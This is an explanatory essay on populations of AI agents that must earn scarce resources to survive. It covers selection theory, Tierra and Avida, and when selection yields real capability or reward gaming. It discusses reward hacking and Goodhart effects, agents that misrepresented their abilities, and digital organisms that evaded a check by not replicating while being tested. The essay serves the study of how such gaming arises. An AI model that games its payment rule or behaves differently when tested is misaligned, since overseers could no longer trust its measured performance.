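# Making AI agents earn a scarce resource to survive: when selection produces capability and when it produces gaming

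## How a population of agents is made to earn its survival

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out. Most agents run for as long as somebody pays for the computer, but in one line of research they must earn the resources they need to keep running. Each agent holds a stock of something scarce: processor time, memory, energy, money, or tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and that its provider charges for. An agent adds to its stock by doing work. When the stock runs out, the software that manages the population deletes the agent and replaces it with an altered copy of one that still has some left. The idea goes back to artificial life, the study of lifelike systems in software, where self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida competed for processor time in the 1990s. Researchers now do much the same with neural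 networks and large language models.

This approach is appealing because a designer who doesn't know how to do a task well can still pay for good results, remove the agents that fail to deliver them, and wait. But removal depends on what agents earn, and earning is never quite the same as doing what the designer wanted. As a result, some populations end up full of skilled workers and others full of agents that have found an easier way to get paid.

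### The loop

The operator starts with a fixed number of agents and gives each an opening balance. In every round each agent works on the intended task, meaning whatever the designer or buyer actually wants from it. A payment rule decides which outcomes add to the balance, and by how much. The operator then subtracts upkeep, a regular charge for existing or for computing. For agent i, one round looks like this:

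bᵢ(next) = bᵢ(now) + pᵢ − uᵢ

Here b is the balance, p the agent's income in the round and u its upkeep. An agent whose balance falls below zero is bankrupt and leaves the population. Before the next round, the operator fills each vacancy by picking a parent from the survivors, copying whatever part of it can be inherited, changing the copy slightly and giving the new agent a fresh balance.

The opening balance gives agents a grace period. An agent that starts with 1,000 units and loses 50 a round lasts about twenty rounds, so in a short experiment an agent that can't earn enough to survive can still look healthy.

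Selection in this cycle can act on which agents go bankrupt and on which become parents. If parents are chosen at random from the survivors, an agent that just breaks even is as likely to be chosen as one that grows rich. If only the richest become parents, the population can change even when bankruptcies are rare. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of selection in a market for arithmetic answers, replacing each bankrupt agent with a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable survivors.

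### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and how many successors they leave (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in that success (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that the argument does not depend on genes, and that cultural inheritance would work just as well. The argument also applies to nonliving things. He cited test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules, supplied with raw materials and a copying enzyme, evolved variants that copied themselves faster when a raw material ran short.

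Programs in a population vary because the system occasionally swaps, drops or inserts an instruction when it copies their code. In some early systems, almost any change to the code stopped it from working, so most offspring of a successful program failed and useful changes did not accumulate.

A neural network's behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Copying the weights provides heredity, and adding a little random noise to the copy provides variation. If the parent learned while it was running, the designer also has to decide whether the copy inherits the trained weights or the ones the parent started with. This choice changes how the population evolves.

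Populations of prompted language models are unusual because every agent may be calling the same underlying model. The agents differ in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the prompt was the only thing that varied between agents and the only thing that a copy inherited from its parent. A language model made the changes, following an instruction to rewrite the parent's prompt with variation. Such changes are hardly random. For example, a model may tend to make prompts longer or more careful, and the whole population then drifts towards long, careful prompts whether or not they earn anything. This tendency is called a mutation bias and is easy to mistake for selection.

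In all of these systems, agents' balances are supposed to determine which traits spread more than others. They do so only if earnings depend on something that copies inherit. An agent that survived because it drew easy questions can't pass that luck on to its copies. Where luck decides most bankruptcies, agents can be replaced quickly without the population adapting. Change caused by chance in which agents are removed and which are copied is called drift.

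Lewontin wrote that a shortage of resources is "not integral to the argument" for selection. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. In a population of agents, scarcity affects which traits selection favours. Where every agent must cover its upkeep, the traits that spread are those that help an agent earn or economise. If a designer floods the population with resources, selection continues but favours whatever gets copied fastest.

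### Ranking agents by a score, or letting them go broke

There are two ways to decide which agents survive, and writers on the subject often treat them as opposites. In the first, the designer grades each agent with a formula and copies the highest scorers. Most evolutionary algorithms work this way, including tools that breed better prompts for language models. In the second, the designer assigns no grades. Agents survive if they earn enough to cover their costs, and fitness is simply a record of which ones did. Pilgrim and colleagues draw this contrast and place their market in the second group, where selection "emerges from market dynamics".

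The contrast is a matter of degree. Their design ranks survivors by profit before choosing a parent, and they concede that it resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.

Agents can cheat even in a population without an explicit score, because some rule still determines which events add to their balances. In a market, a buyer decides whether to accept the work; in a world of self-copying programs, a scheduler hands out processor time. Each of these allocation rules is distinct from the task the designer has in mind. An agent can persist by fooling the buyer, by drawing more time from the scheduler than the designer meant to allow, or by doing so little that it needs almost no resources to keep running. Dropping the explicit score may even make cheating harder to police. A critic can read a written formula, but a market's allocation rule is spread across prices,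 acceptance checks and accounting code, and nobody may have looked at it as a whole.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Gaming means earning through features of the payment rule that do not serve the intended task. The nearest term in machine learning is reward hacking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition. Let π and π′ be two policies, that is, two complete ways of behaving. Let J₁ be the total reward that a policy can expect under one reward function and J₂ the total under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if some π and π′ exist for which

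J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂. If J₁ is what the agent earns and J₂ is what the designer wanted, the agent can earn more by doing worse at what the designer wanted.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally worth cleaning. If the owner pays only for the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic earns more than one that cleans the other two rooms, though it does half as much good. If the owner pays for the attic and the bedroom, no robot can earn more than another while doing less good, even though the rule still ignores the kitchen. Leaving something out of a payment rule is therefore sometimes harmless, but rarely so in general. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that when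 all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so rewards everything equally. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

That last result matters for a population because copying and mutation keep adding new agents. A payment rule may rank a finite set of twenty founders without ever putting a worse agent above a better one, but this doesn't guarantee that it will rank their descendants correctly. Each round of mutation can produce an agent that the rule misranks.

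*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this definition as canonical but notes how strict it is. A single bad pair makes a rule hackable, even if no agent would ever come near that pair, so a hackable rule may never be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and co-workers, who built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. They also describe a typical course, in which both rewards rise together for a while and then the true one collapses as the other keeps rising. A designer who stops watching while both are rising will miss the collapse.

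*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a looser and more practical division. In the first case, the reward is wrong, and the agent does something useless that is valid under the scoring rules. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. The first requires changing the reward and the second requires repairing the environment, although the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and environment together specify the task.

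Behind all this stands Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which it can happen. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates them with height as a stand-in for basketball talent:

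- Regressional: choosing on the measure also chooses the error in the measure. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best one, who is 6′3″.
- Extremal: at extreme values the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: acting on one of two correlated things need not move the other. Practising basketball does not make anyone taller.
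- Adversarial: somebody with other aims learns what the measure is and bends it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regressional case as M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M is the measure, which in a population of agents is earnings. With any inexact measure, a high M usually reflects both a high G and a lucky error. The first two variants need only selection pressure, which Manheim and Garrabrant say includes evolution, so they can occur among agents that understand nothing about how they get paid. The adversarial variant needs agents with aims of their own, which a language model that can read the payment rule could plausibly have.

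The damage from selecting on an imperfect measure depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, with long tails favouring a Goodhart effect. A payment rule that is slightly wrong everywhere may therefore be safer than one that is almost always accurate but very rarely pays a huge amount for nothing, because selection is good at finding that rare case and filling the population with agents that exploit it.

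### Four things that can happen to the survivors

Suppose agents answer customers' questions for a shop, and an agent earns credit whenever the customer does not write back within a day. After many rounds, the surviving agents earn well. At least four explanations are possible, and they call for different responses.

The survivors may have become good at answering questions. Capability here means skill at the intended task that remains when the payment rule or the test questions change, so capable agents would still do well on new products and under a different measure of success. The survivors may instead be gaming the payment rule by telling every customer to wait two days before writing again.

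A less noticeable possibility is that the answers are as correct as before but have become curt, because tokens cost money and courtesy earns none. The agents have lost a quality that nobody rewarded, but they haven't exploited anything, so an inspector looking for tricks would find none. Finally, some agents may live off the rest, for instance by resubmitting answers that a neighbour used its own tokens to produce. An agent that survives on others' resources or work is a parasite, and a population can contain many of them while its average earnings look fine. Lewontin describes the same thing in tumours, where certain cell types reproduce fast enough to crowd out the normal ones.

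The curt answers would also count as reward hacking under the formal definition, which requires only that the reward and the intended goal rank two behaviours in opposite orders. Pilgrim and colleagues resist the label for the similar decline in their market because no individual agent exploited a specification. A practical reason to side with them is that these problems need different remedies. A loophole needs closing, a neglected quality needs a reward or a minimum standard, and a parasite problem needs a way to protect each agent's work from the others.

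### The arithmetic of selection

The loss of a quality the market doesn't pay for is the least intuitive of these outcomes. A small calculation with four hypothetical agents shows how it happens. The market charges them for computing and pays the same for any answer, right or wrong. Skill is the share of questions an agent answers correctly. The last column counts each agent's descendants in the next round, including the agent itself if it survives.

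| Agent | Skill | Running cost | Copies in next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 300 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 200 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 100 | 2 |

The next round consists of B, C and two of D. Mean running cost has fallen from 250 to 175, as expected. Mean skill has also fallen, from 0.55 to 0.375, although nobody selected on skill, because the skilled agents were the expensive ones and were removed for their cost.

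The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, splits any such change into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The trait under study, z, is skill here, z̄ is average skill, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. The number of copies an agent leaves is w, with average w̄. Cov(w, z), the covariance of copies and skill, is calculated by multiplying each agent's difference from the average number of copies by its difference from average skill, then averaging the products. It is negative when more skilled agents tend to leave fewer copies. In the second part, Δz is the difference between an agent's skill and the average skill of its descendants, and E is an average over the agents of the first round.

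With four agents before and four after, w̄ is 1. The covariance of copies and skill is −0.175. If the copies are exact, Δz is zero, so the first part accounts for the whole drop in average skill from 0.55 to 0.375. If copying instead improves every descendant's skill by 0.05, the second part becomes +0.05 and average skill falls by only 0.125. A mutation bias can therefore hide the effect of selection or be mistaken for it.

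*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes the first part as the abstract expression of selection and the second as everything else. Critics have called the equation a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but values it for cleanly separating the two parts. The equation describes a round that has already happened, and on its own it lacks the information to follow a population through many rounds. The covariance also doesn't distinguish selection from luck. If A had gone bankrupt by accident, the figures would be identical, so experimenters need a neutral run, which is a control with the same copying and variation but with random removal and random parents.

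The breeder's equation predicts how selection in one generation changes the next. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) gives it for a single trait as R = h²S. S is the selection differential, the amount by which selection shifts the trait's average within a generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation that passes to offspring, and R is the change that carries over to the next generation. If heritability is zero, a designer can keep removing bad agents and get no lasting improvement.

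For two traits the equation becomes

R₁ = V₁β₁ + C₁₂β₂
R₂ = V₂β₂ + C₁₂β₁

R₁ and R₂ are the changes in the averages of the two traits. V₁ and V₂ are their heritable variances, and C₁₂ is their heritable covariance, which measures how much the traits are inherited together. Each β is a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness associated with a one-unit increase in that trait when the other is held fixed. For any number of traits, the equation becomes R = Gβ, with β = P⁻¹S. G is the matrix of heritable variances and covariances, P is the corresponding matrix for the observed traits, P⁻¹ is the inverse of P, and S lists the selection differentials. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to estimate the gradients from field data by regression.

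Let trait 1 be cost and trait 2 be skill. Among the four agents, the variance of cost is 12,500 and the covariance of cost and skill is 30. Skill has no direct effect on selection in this market, so β₂ is zero. The gradient on cost is −75 ÷ 12,500, or −0.006 copies per unit of cost. If copies inherit everything, the predicted change in skill is 30 × −0.006 = −0.18, very close to the −0.175 in the example. The entire predicted fall comes through C₁₂, the covariance of cost and skill. Skill is therefore a correlated trait, meaning one that changes because selection acts on a trait it covaries with.

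In nature, too, selection can change a trait that doesn't itself help survival. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes a study of 634 Darwin's finches, of which only 15 per cent survived from 1976 to 1977. Heavier birds with deeper bills were more likely to survive. Longer bills gave no advantage of their own (the estimated selection gradient on length was slightly negative), but the average bill was still about 3 per cent longer in the next generation because length is inherited along with weight and depth.

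Estimated gradients can mislead, as the invented agents show. A regression on both traits fits all four agents perfectly, with a gradient of −0.03 on cost and +10 on skill. Taken at face value, this means that 0.1 more skill at the same cost is worth an extra copy, but the market offers no such bonus. Skill and cost have a correlation of 0.997 in this tiny population, so the regression cannot separate their effects. Svensson reviews a long line of similar criticism, including the advice to treat any measured gradient as a hypothesis until an experiment has altered the trait directly. Field biologists have had to cut and glue birds' tail feathers to do that. With software agents, one can often edit the prompt or cap the number of tokens, so there is less excuse for skipping the test.

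### Selection and reaction

An agent that knows it is running out of money may react by writing shorter answers, taking more risks or being less truthful with a buyer. Even a single agent can react this way, quickly and without being copied. Selection changes which variants make up the population, and it can do so even if no agent changes its behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues built their market to isolate selection, so the agents had no memory and got no feedback, and nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt.

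Many experiments on agents under scarcity only test how a model reacts when the researcher tells it that its budget is shrinking. The results may be important, but they don't show what would spread over generations. Studies that use the word "evolve" don't necessarily involve selection either. Pilgrim and colleagues point to work by Ying and co-workers in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities. Each agent reflected on its results and rewrote its own instructions, so the change happened within individual agents. Other designs combine selection with individual change. In a donation game that Vallinder and Hughes ran with language models, the better half of each generation survived and gave advice to the newcomers, who then devised their own strategies. Cooperation rose with one model and fell with another, but without a neutral run the study could not rule out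 that a bias in how newcomers formed strategies had caused the change.

The Price equation helps to sort such cases. Its second term includes both mutation bias and any change in the behaviour of an agent that stays in the population. A study that reports only the population average before and after combines the two terms. Separating them requires a record of which agent descends from which, plus a neutral run. It also helps to put what the survivors pass on into fresh agents that have no information about any balance, and check whether the behaviour persists.

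## Choosing the scarce resource and the work that earns it

A designer who wants agents to earn their survival has to decide separately what they will run short of and what they can do to get more. Processor time, for example, can be scarce without any task attached, in which case agents compete only over how well they use it, or the designer can offer extra processor time in return for particular work. Tierra and Avida, two artificial life systems from the 1990s, differ in this respect but are otherwise similar. In both, the agents are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer. Programs in Avida get extra processor time for computing logic functions, whereas those in Tierra have no set task.

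In both systems, the simulated computer has a fixed amount of room. A program that gets little processor time, or wastes what it gets, copies itself slowly, and the descendants of faster programs gradually replace it. No program goes bankrupt in the strict sense, because neither system keeps a balance that can fall below zero.

### Tierra's two queues

The ecologist Thomas Ray began running Tierra in 1990. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) likened processor time to the energy that living things draw from the sun, and memory to the space they live in. He deliberately set no task, arguing that selection can never be as creative as it is in nature if the experimenter fixes the criteria for success in advance.

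Each run starts from a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which was written to debug the simulator and only copies itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a memory block of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The first copy takes 839 processor steps. Soon about 375 programs and their half-finished offspring fill most of the memory, which holds about 60,000 instructions.

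Two queues then ration processor time and memory. The first, the slicer, is circular and gives each program a short turn on the processor. A newborn program joins it at the point where it will wait longest for its first turn. The second, the reaper, removes programs whenever memory is more than about 80 per cent full. Newborns enter at the bottom, and the reaper removes the program at the top. A program can move up a place by executing an instruction that causes an error, and down a place by succeeding at either of two instructions that are easy to get wrong. Faulty programs therefore tend to be removed early, but the risk of removal rises with age for every program. Programs don't have to keep earning resources to stay alive, but slow ones leave fewer copies before they are removed.

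### How the length of a turn decides which programs win

The slicer is the nearest thing Tierra has to a payment rule, and one setting in it has a very large effect. As Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, explains, the experimenter can make the length of a turn proportional to the program's size raised to some power, k. Suppose a program of length L executes c instructions for every one it copies, so that a complete copy takes cL. If its turn lasts aLᵏ instructions, where a is a constant, the number of turns it needs per offspring is

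cL ÷ aLᵏ = (c/a) × L¹⁻ᵏ

When k is 0, every program gets an equally long turn, so a program half as long reproduces twice as often. When k is 1, program length cancels out and only c matters, which is how efficiently the program copies itself. When k is above 1, longer programs have the advantage because they need fewer turns to reproduce.

The runs matched this arithmetic. Under rules that favoured small size, the programs evolved to be shorter. The smallest program that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and took 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, a 5.75-fold gain. Other runs with identical settings got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even with more time. Under rules that favoured large programs, sizes usually climbed to a plateau in the upper hundreds, and in one run they passed 23,000. Under neutral rules, programs stayed near the ancestor's size for long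 periods, then jumped abruptly to lengths of 400 to 800.

Even when the rules favoured small programs, success depended on how many instructions a program executed to copy itself, as well as on its length. In head-to-head trials, a 79-instruction program coexisted indefinitely with an 80-instruction one and took about six million simulator steps to eliminate a 93-instruction one. But it eliminated one 89-instruction program in under a million steps, because that program executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to make a copy.

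Tying the length of a turn to size also opened a loophole. In one run of fifteen billion instructions, the slicer gave each program a turn equal to the size of the memory block it held. A program from the end of that run had only 36 instructions but requested 72 cells of memory, leaving half of them unused, and so got twice the processor time. It needed extra instructions in its copying loop to keep the count straight, which added three steps per pass, but the doubled processor time more than made up for them. It also repeated the useful steps three times within the loop, which programmers call unrolling the loop. It spent six processor steps on each instruction it copied, compared with ten for the ancestor. Ray put the effective figure at three after accounting for the doubled processor time.

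Strictly speaking, there was nothing to game, because he had set no task, and he reports this as an adaptation. But the unrolled loop and the padded memory request are very different kinds of improvement. Unrolling the loop saves processor time under any slicer. Padding the request helps only because this slicer measured the memory a program requested, and it would only be a disadvantage if the slicer measured code. A designer who had lengthened the turns to compensate programs for carrying more instructions would have been rewarding empty memory cells.

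### Parasites and the programs that exploit them

Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's memory, but any program may read or execute another's code. An instruction calls a routine by giving a short pattern, and the system searches nearby memory for the complementary pattern. Ray chose this scheme because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. The scheme made programs easier to evolve and also made parasites possible.

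The pattern that marks the start of the ancestor's copying routine differs by one bit from the pattern that marks the program's end. If a mutation flips that bit, the program's search for its own end stops too early, at the copying routine. It then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that size, without a copying routine. The offspring can reproduce only when it is next to a complete program, whose copying routine it finds and uses. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

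The parasite runs the neighbour's copying routine on its own processor time, so the host loses nothing directly. Because the parasite doesn't carry the routine itself, it has far less to copy and reproduces faster. If parasites multiply too much, hosts become scarce. Parasites then fail to find a copying routine and produce errors, which move them up the reaper's queue. As the parasites disappear, the hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

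Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed one on either side of a 45-instruction parasite, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. Resistant programs dominated some runs for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite got past whatever protected them. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction parasites, and none of them could infect the resistant programs.

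A more drastic response appeared in programs he called hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control to the parasite's code. Instead, it loads the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. The original parasites had only borrowed instructions, but hyper-parasites took processor time, the scarce resource, and drove the parasites to extinction.

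The next stage depended on the resulting uniformity. Programs of 61 instructions began to spread. Each relied on a neighbour to pass execution back to it, which allowed it to be shorter but meant it could reproduce only beside others like itself. Then a program of 27 instructions evolved that sat between two such neighbours and captured execution as it passed from one to the other.

Besides doing damage, parasites can help preserve diversity. In one experiment, Ray stocked the memory with host programs of twenty different sizes and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, counting the parasite. He compared the effect to that of a keystone species, which stops the strongest competitors from excluding the rest.

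Tierra therefore produced real gains in efficiency and a great deal of ecological invention, but nothing a customer could use. Ray described his programs as "algorithms that do no useful work". They became better at copying themselves and at surviving one another because the two queues selected for nothing else. When a population of more modern agents shows impressive and unplanned behaviour, that behaviour may likewise be a sophisticated response to the other agents and have no value outside the simulation.

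Newer experiments mostly support this point, but also show that scale matters. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes populations of over 60,000 agents, each with its own evolved neural network and no explicit reward. The agents evolved to travel long distances for resources, find food by sight and prey on one another. Some of these behaviours appeared only when the environment and population were large enough. The absence of predators in a small trial population is therefore weak evidence that a larger one will have none.

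Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start, so Tierra doesn't show whether a designer has to supply that ability. *Computational Life* (2024) found that self-copying programs tend to arise even from random code that can interact and modify itself, with no explicit measure of fitness. A population may therefore become good at copying before anyone rewards it for anything. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, then studied how such a program is found separately from how it takes over the population. Their system, BFF, joins random pairs of 64-byte programs, runs them as one and splits them again. On average, it produced the first copier after 5 million programs. Drawing programs at random from all possible bytes took 29 million, but drawing them so that about half the bytes were working instructions took only 450,000. Interaction was necessary for a copier to spread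 but gave no special help in finding one. At least in BFF, competition for space determines which programs fill the population, while the supply of good variants depends more on how the system generates them.

### Avida: processor time as payment for work

Ray had already suggested getting useful work out of Tierra by inserting application code into each program and rewarding the program with processor time according to how well that code performed. The physicist Christoph Adami came across Tierra after moving to Caltech in 1992, and he and his students built Avida on a similar idea. The most important difference from Tierra, he told O'Neill (2003) in *Digital Evolution*, is "the possibility of rewards to programs if they accomplish interesting things". They needed about five years to understand the system well enough to rely on it. They would leave Avida running overnight and find in the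 morning that a bug in the simulated world had sent evolution on a strange course.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability can evolve from nothing. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, 15 for copying and 35 blank. Every program received a basic supply of processor time in proportion to its length, so extra code was no handicap in itself. As in Tierra when k is 1, this neutrality toward length leaves room for instructions that do something besides copying.

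A program could increase its supply by reading in 32-bit strings and writing out the correct result of one of nine logic functions. The programming language had only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. A program had to build every other function from one or more nand instructions combined with other code. Each function multiplied the program's supply by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations needed to compute it.

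| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Supply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
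| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply together. A program that performs NOT and AND gets 2 × 4 = 8 times the basic supply, and one that performs all nine gets 2²⁵ times, or about 34 million. These are relative shares, because all the programs draw on the same total. A program's expected rate of reproduction is

fitness = (genome length ÷ processor time needed to copy) × product of rewards

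It can therefore rise through more economical copying, which is what happened in Tierra, or through more logic functions.

Two details of this reward rule made it hard to exploit. The output had to be right at all 32 positions, so a near miss or a lucky guess earned almost nothing on average. Each function was also rewarded only once in a program's life, so repeating NOT earned nothing more. The rule did not depend on how a program reached its answer, but this matters little for a logic function, where the whole task is to produce the right output. In another experiment, Avida programs did evade a different kind of check, by not replicating while they were being tested. Few tasks that a buyer would want done are as easy to verify as a logic function.

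### Why the simpler functions had to pay

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations under these rewards, for a little under 16,000 generations measured at the ancestor's speed. EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 23 of them. It did not evolve in any of another 50 populations, in which EQU still multiplied the supply by 32 but the eight simpler functions earned nothing.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The second group also had more opportunities to evolve EQU. Its programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster, and an average population produced 21.5 million different genomes, against 12.2 million in the group where every function was rewarded. The reward for EQU was the same in both groups, but in the second a half-useful program had no advantage that would help it spread. EQU might still evolve occasionally under these conditions, since zero out of 50 is compatible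 with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, but that is far below 46 per cent.

In one successful population, Lenski and colleagues traced the most common final program back to the ancestor through 344 steps, each a generation in which parent and offspring differed genetically. EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change immediately before EQU was among the most harmful, destroying the NAND function and cutting fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that damaged genome. Yet when the researchers reversed that change in the first program that could perform EQU, it could no longer do so. Across all 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five, and in three of these EQU depended on it. A population that immediately removed every program less fit than its parent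 would have lost those routes to EQU.

In the knock-out tests, the researchers took the first program in the traced lineage that could perform EQU, replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank, and checked which functions survived. Thirty-five of the replacements destroyed EQU, so the function relied on more than half of the program's code even though a single mutation had produced it. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program performed. This is the most direct evidence for why rewarding simple functions mattered. The rewards had kept useful code in the population, and EQU was largely built from it.

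The same test on the first EQU program from each of the 23 populations found between 17 and 43 necessary instructions, with a median of 28. These counts are minimums, because removing one instruction at a time can't reveal a part that has a duplicate. The lowest count, 17, was below the 19 instructions in the shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand, and on inspection the genome it came from had some duplicated parts.

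Reusing old code often broke what it used to do. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. In the traced lineage it destroyed AND, which had been worth a factor of 4, but EQU was worth a factor of 32, so the net gain was a factor of 8. Twenty of the 23 mutations would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward. The steep rise in rewards therefore made EQU worth gaining even when that meant losing a simpler function.

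The researchers expected some readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the very functions from which EQU could be built. They answered that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer for a biologist, but it may reassure a designer of agents less, because it seems to mean that someone has to know the steps to a solution before selection can find it. The biologist Francisco Ayala made the point more broadly when he told O'Neill that "computers can give you only what you put in."

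Another part of the experiment weakens this objection considerably. Lenski and colleagues ran ten populations in each of 36 further environments, leaving a different function or pair of functions unrewarded in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function was essential. It evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34 per cent), which is not clearly different from the 46 per cent when every function was rewarded. The designer needed to reward a reasonable variety of easier tasks in the same field, but did not need to know which steps would lead to EQU.

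A recent experiment suggests that the kind of easier work that earns the reward also matters. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with about half a million random 32-byte programs, none of which could copy itself. They divided these among 32 separate grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to compute. A program that computed it correctly interacted with another program with probability 1 instead of 0.3, so it had more chances to copy itself if it had evolved a way to do so. In Avida, by contrast, programs can copy themselves from the start, and extra processor time directly speeds up the copying.

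Populations working in isolation on one hard polynomial consistently failed, even when the reward rule favoured incremental improvement. Populations solved the hard polynomials reliably only when different grids worked on different tasks and occasionally exchanged programs. In the standard set-up, 5 per cent of interactions were with a partner drawn from the whole population. Rewarding an agent for getting closer to the right answer may therefore be a poor substitute for rewarding other agents for completing simpler tasks. The simpler solutions are useful for their own tasks, and some later become good starting points for harder ones.

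The experiment also showed how copying and work can compete for the same space. The earliest copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and as they spread, the number of polynomials solved fell. It recovered once a copier evolved that needed only a few bytes. This compact copier was also better at surviving mutation and took over even without tasks, so the reward for solving polynomials sped up the transition but did not cause it. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction it relied on, another compact design took over, but only populations with tasks completed the change within ten million rounds.

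### Rewards that shrink as more agents claim them

In the EQU experiment, the reward for a function stayed the same however many programs performed it. A program gained nothing by avoiding the functions its neighbours performed, and the most successful program in the traced population eventually performed all nine. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) changed this one feature by giving each function its own pool of reward, which ran down as programs used it.

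Let R be the amount in a pool, I the inflow in each unit of time and C the amount that programs consume. Chow (2005), in *Speciation in Digital Organisms*, gives the outflow as 1 per cent of whatever is in the pool, so that

R(next) = R + I − 0.01R − C

When the pool settles, R stops changing and C equals I − 0.01R, so the programs together cannot take out more than flows in. If n programs share the pool, their average income from it is less than I ÷ n, and each additional program lowers that average.

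Suppose 100 agents can do either of two jobs that take the same resources to perform, and each job provides 100 units per round, split equally among the agents doing it. If 90 agents do the first job, they get about 1.1 units each, while the 10 doing the second get 10 each. The second group can use more units to copy itself, so it grows and each member's share shrinks, until 50 agents do each job. If the first job provided 150 units and the second 50, the numbers would settle at 75 and 25. An agent doing a neglected job has an advantage because few others do it, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection. This keeps several kinds of agent in the population, whereas a fixed reward per agent would let the best kind take over.

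In the experiment, 3,000 programs shared nine pools with equal inflows. There was no geography, so any program could compete with any other. Chow and colleagues varied the inflow from 0.1 to 100,000 units and counted the resulting species, defined as clusters of closely related programs. With very little inflow, there was about one species. The number peaked at an average of about 3.5 when the inflow was 10, stayed near three at 100 and 1,000, and fell again at the highest levels. Running some of the populations for twice as long made little difference. The most species in any population was six.

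They also tested the explanation. They took each species in turn from a population of six and introduced it in small numbers to the other five. All six grew from rarity to a stable share of the population. If one species had simply been better than the rest, most of the six would not have done so.

The two ends of the range failed for different reasons. When the pools were nearly empty, performing a function used more processor time than it earned, so programs relied on their basic supply. When the pools were overflowing, the easiest functions could support every program, and performing harder ones brought no advantage. Selection then favoured whichever program copied itself fastest, and one species that performed only easy functions took over, much as in Tierra.

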